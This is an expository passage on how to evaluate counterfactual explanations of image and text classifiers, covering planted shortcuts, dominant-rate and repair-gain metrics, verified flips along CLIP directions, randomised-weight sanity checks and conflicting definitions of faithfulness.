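| Dark hair and beard | 4 | 0.98 |

Either change alone leaves the classifier undecided. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* describes the trade-off that arises when a classifier relies on two features about equally. Editing one feature flips the answer only about half the time, while editing both flips it reliably but is harder to interpret. Making all four versions and reporting their logits solves the problem, because the table then shows that each change adds 4 to the logit.

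SCE is meant to separate the features automatically by making one counterfactual, blocking the changes it used, and searching for another. The blocking works by image region, so it can separate hair from a beard but not an object's hue from its shape. Zeid and Bender block changes in a similar way in their later method, and still define a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change that flips the prediction.

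So the two positions conflict less than they seem to. An auditor who doesn't know what a classifier uses should start with unrestricted edits, because a list of fixed attributes would rule out some possible answers. Once a beard appears in those edits, the auditor should test it with the hair and everything else held fixed.

### Planting a shortcut

For most classifiers, nobody knows the right explanation, so researchers have nothing to compare an edit with. They can get around this by planting a shortcut in the training data and testing whether the edits reveal it.

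Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs. The link between the fluid and the view (whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front) grew stronger from one classifier's training data to the next, starting from no link. When the researchers edited the view, the prediction changed 11% of the time for the classifier trained without the link and 47% of the time for the one with the strongest link. The classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so this standard performance measure did little to reveal their reliance on the view.

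The edits were imperfect. In a separate test of the editing network, an attribute reader still found the original fluid status after 72.6% of view edits, compared with 82.7% of age edits. The view edits may have changed the appearance of the fluid too, which could explain some of the 11%. Such changes can't easily explain the rise to 47%, because the same editing method was used for all ten classifiers. With only one classifier and no such comparison, a rate of 20% would be hard to interpret.

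Bender and colleagues planted a shortcut in Square, their artificial dataset. The brightness of the small square defines the class, but in the training data the brightness of the background goes along with it. The background covers far more pixels, and the classifier learns to use it. A faithful edit should therefore usually change the background. Their dominant rate measures this:

$$\text{DR} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

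$R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the dominant feature outweighs its competitor in the classifier, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often the edits change the dominant feature. If the background dominates in 90% of cases and the edits change it in 30%, the dominant rate is 33%.

### Repairing the classifier

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to fix the classifier. In Bender and colleagues' repair experiments, a simulated user who knows the correct labels picks out the edits that changed only the irrelevant feature. The researchers retrain the classifier with these edits added, as in the example of the bearded blond man, and measure its accuracy on test data without the planted link:

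$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error before}}$$

If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the error falls from 40% to 10%, a gain of 75%. Each cell below gives the dominant rate, then the gain, in per cent.

| Method | Square | Smiling, with copyright tag | Tumour in tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 36.7 / 0.0 | 70.0 / 37.8 | 12.8 / 7.0 |
| DiME | 0.0 / 9.3 | 74.7 / 3.0 | 2.1 / −3.8 |
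| FastDiME | 7.4 / −3.3 | 86.6 / 8.3 | 64.5 / 16.3 |
| SCE | 103.9 / 93.4 | 81.7 / 69.6 | 64.8 / 22.0 |

A dominant rate of exactly 100% matches the classifier, though Bender and colleagues treat a higher rate as better. SCE's 103.9% on Square means its edits changed the background slightly more often than the background dominated.

A high dominant rate isn't enough either. On the faces with a copyright tag, FastDiME had the highest rate of the four but a gain of only 8.3%. A second classifier had confirmed few of its flips on that task, so most of them probably depended on patterns that would do little to improve a retrained classifier.

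*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* recommends reading the gain before any other score because it depends on the retrained classifier's accuracy on real, balanced data. A pattern that fools the second classifier shouldn't improve that accuracy. This argument is convincing when the gain is high, but a low gain is ambiguous because the edits may be wrong, too few of them may have flipped the answer, or the retraining may have gone badly.

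The gain also varies with the experimental setup and with how the reviewer judges the edits. On Square, DiME's gain was 9.3% in 2025 and 69.1% in the 2026 study, while SCE's was 93.4% and 90.6%. In a hair-colour test of the 2026 method, the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9% when the reviewer judged whole groups of edits at once instead of each edit separately.

Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the classifier by adding X-rays with an edited view to its training data. Under the strongest link, editing the view then changed 11.5% of predictions, down from 59.3% without the repair. A gain on real images would be stronger evidence that the repair worked, because the classifier may have learned to ignore the editing program's version of a changed view rather than the view itself.

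### Ranking features by verified flips

A planted shortcut tests the explanation method, but an auditor of a real classifier doesn't know in advance what to look for. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* offers a way to search. It starts with a public dictionary of 6,144 directions in the internal representation of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. Moving an image's representation along one direction should change one visual property, such as the presence of a water jet. The search then works as follows:

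1. Fit a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from a small number of directions. These directions are the candidates.
2. Move each image's representation along each candidate direction, staying within the range found in real images. If the formula predicts a different answer, count a latent flip and turn the new representation into a picture.
3. Run the real classifier on the picture and see whether its answer changed.
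4. Encode the picture again. If the classifier's answer changed and the property moved in the requested direction, count a verified flip.

In the first trial, a classifier learned to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats on photographs chosen to plant a shortcut, so that a jet of water was enough to identify the class. The water-jet direction had the most latent flips, 444, of which 109 changed the real classifier's answer and 92 passed the final check. A direction with the automatic label "hertfordshire" had the second most, 309, but only 4 were verified. An auditor who relied on the formula would have spent time on a feature that hardly affected the classifier.

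The second trial used ordinary photographs of freight cars and passenger cars, with nothing planted. The top direction changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. Rail tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti came third. Earlier researchers had reported the graffiti, but the tracks were a new finding. The track direction represented a central view down a receding track, and the classifier labeled an empty track as a freight car.

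Many of the track edits recomposed the whole scene, so they would fail almost any preserved-attributes check. The final step of the search doesn't detect this because it checks only whether the intended property changed. The edits give good reason to suspect that the tracks influenced the classifier's answer, but they can't show that the tracks alone changed it.

The repair results are also inconclusive. Retraining raised the average accuracy over four groups (freight or passenger, with or without tracks) from 96.4% to 97.2%. Only 28 of the freight cars and 17 of the passenger cars in the test had tracks, and the original classifier misclassified one of each. Correcting that one freight car would raise the average by $1/28 \div 4$, or 0.9 points, which is more than the 0.8-point improvement from retraining.

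Real examples can help confirm a suspected shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, screens each suspected cue before making counterfactuals. It takes real examples that contain the cue but don't have the label the cue suggests. It then tests whether the classifier predicts the suggested label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent.

Suppose an evaluator uses this approach to test whether beards affect the classifier's answer. The classifier wrongly answers "non-blond" for 60 of 300 blond people with beards (20%) and 15 of 300 without (5%). A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, but the bearded people may also differ in age, sex or lighting, so the photographs can't isolate the beard's effect. Editing only the beard can avoid this problem, though the edit may damage the image. If the beard appears to affect the answer in both tests, the evidence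 is much stronger than from either alone.

### Explaining a classifier that knows nothing

An editing program may produce convincing pictures that depend little on the classifier it is supposed to explain. A useful control is to replace the classifier's learned weights with random ones, run the program again and compare the edits.

The control comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested heat maps of the pixels that influence a classifier. For a linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a gradient-based explanation is the two weights, so changing the weights must change the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, justifies the test by arguing that an explanation is probably generic and uninformative about the model if it stays the same after randomisation.

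Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) compared seven classifiers, one of them randomised, in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. The random classifier assigned none of the edits made for it to the target class, but five trained classifiers assigned between 14% and 23% of them to that class. The program had made some pictures look more like leopards or pizzas, although the classifier being explained held no information about either.

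Väth and colleagues traced this to a second, adversarially trained classifier that helped guide the edits. Without it, the rates fell to between 0% and 4%. Their remedy is to discard any edit that doesn't change the explained classifier's prediction, which would remove all the edits made for the random classifier.

That remedy doesn't remove the helper's influence on edits that do flip the answer. For AlexNet, an older trained classifier in the comparison, the flip rate was 99% with the helper and 98% without it. But ConvNeXt, another network, assigned 38% of the edits to the target class with the helper and only 8% without it. The helper made the edits look more like the target class, so people may wrongly assume that the features they see are the ones AlexNet uses to recognize that class.

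*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) warns against scoring explanations by how much they change. If only the top layers are random, some of the network's activity barely changes, so a good explanation should keep some of its original form. A noisy explanation may change more and score better just because of the noise. Randomising every weight avoids preserving that activity, and repeating the edit for the unchanged classifier shows how much the pictures vary even when the weights stay the same.

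The control doesn't suit every editing program. If a user asks a program to paint the cylinder green and the program doesn't use the classifier, the picture will be the same whatever the classifier's weights are. All the evidence about the classifier then comes from its response to the picture.

### Competing definitions of faithfulness

These tests don't all measure the same thing, and researchers disagree about what a faithful explanation is. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterfactual as faithful if it is consistent with what the classifier has learned about the target class. The edited input $x'$ should look like a sample from $p_\theta(x \mid t)$, the distribution of inputs for class $t$ that the classifier's weights $\theta$ imply.

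The motivating example uses three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into a 7. The classifier gave all three edits a very high probability of being a 7, but one looked almost exactly like the original 9, another like an adversarial example and the third like a real 7. The realistic edit relied on a separate generative model, so it may show what that model learned about sevens rather than what the classifier learned.

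To measure faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to raise the target class's logit, adding a little noise each time. The results, $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_n$, approximate the classifier's own picture of the class. The unfaithfulness of an edit is its average distance from them:

$$U(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert x' - \hat{x}_i\right\rVert$$

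This differs from asking which factor matters most, as the hue-and-background classifier shows. If $h$ and $b$ must stay between 0 and 1, the generated samples have an average hue of about 0.8 and an average background of about 0.9. Starting from a red object at $b = 0.6$, there are three obvious edits:

| Edit | Resulting $h$ and $b$ | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the hue | 1 and 0.6 | 0.4 |
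| Change only the background | 0 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Change both | 1 and 1 | 0.2 |

By this measure, the hue edit is more faithful than the background edit, although the background edit flips every negative case and the hue edit flips only half. The edit that changes both factors scores best, even though it is the least useful for telling the two factors apart. Altmeyer and colleagues' definition works well for detecting edits that are untypical of the class as the classifier has learned it, but it can conflict with the preserved-attributes check.

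*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals also occur among established criteria for explanations that score or select parts of an input. One criterion, sufficiency, keeps only the selected words and gives a better score when the predicted class's probability falls less. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes the selected words and gives a better score when that probability falls more.

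For example, a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. The review contains "excellent" and "superb", which are redundant for the classifier, and "cheap", which counts separately. With only "excellent" the probability is 0.80, and with only "cheap" it is 0.60, so "excellent" ranks higher on sufficiency. Deleting "excellent" leaves the probability at 0.95, because "superb" is still there, while deleting "cheap" lowers it to 0.80, so "cheap" ranks higher on comprehensiveness.

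Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves open what the explanation claims, which comparisons test the claim, and how to combine the results. Evaluators should justify these choices by how the explanation will be used. Their case study is the notice in which US lenders must give their principal reasons for refusing credit. They analyse attributions and selected features, and say that a similar analysis may extend to counterfactuals.

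It extends quite naturally to the hue edit. "Changing this object's hue changes the answer" needs one comparison, and the edit at $b = 0.6$ confirms it. "The classifier goes mainly by the object's hue" needs comparisons across many rooms and with other factors, and those show that it is wrong when backgrounds vary widely. The same two pictures can therefore support a faithful explanation or an unfaithful one, depending on the words that go with them:

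| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Both checks pass** | Only the object's hue changes, and the target probability rises from 0.27 to 0.98. The caption reads "changing this object's hue changes the answer". | The pictures and probabilities are the same, but the caption reads "the classifier goes mainly by the object's hue". Across varied rooms, the background matters more. |
| **At least one check fails** | An edit meant to change only hair colour adds a beard instead. The caption reads "the classifier also responds to beards", and a separate test of the beard confirms it. | An edit turns the cylinder green and also shrinks it. The caption reads "the classifier uses the object's size", but resizing the cylinder alone has no effect on the output. |
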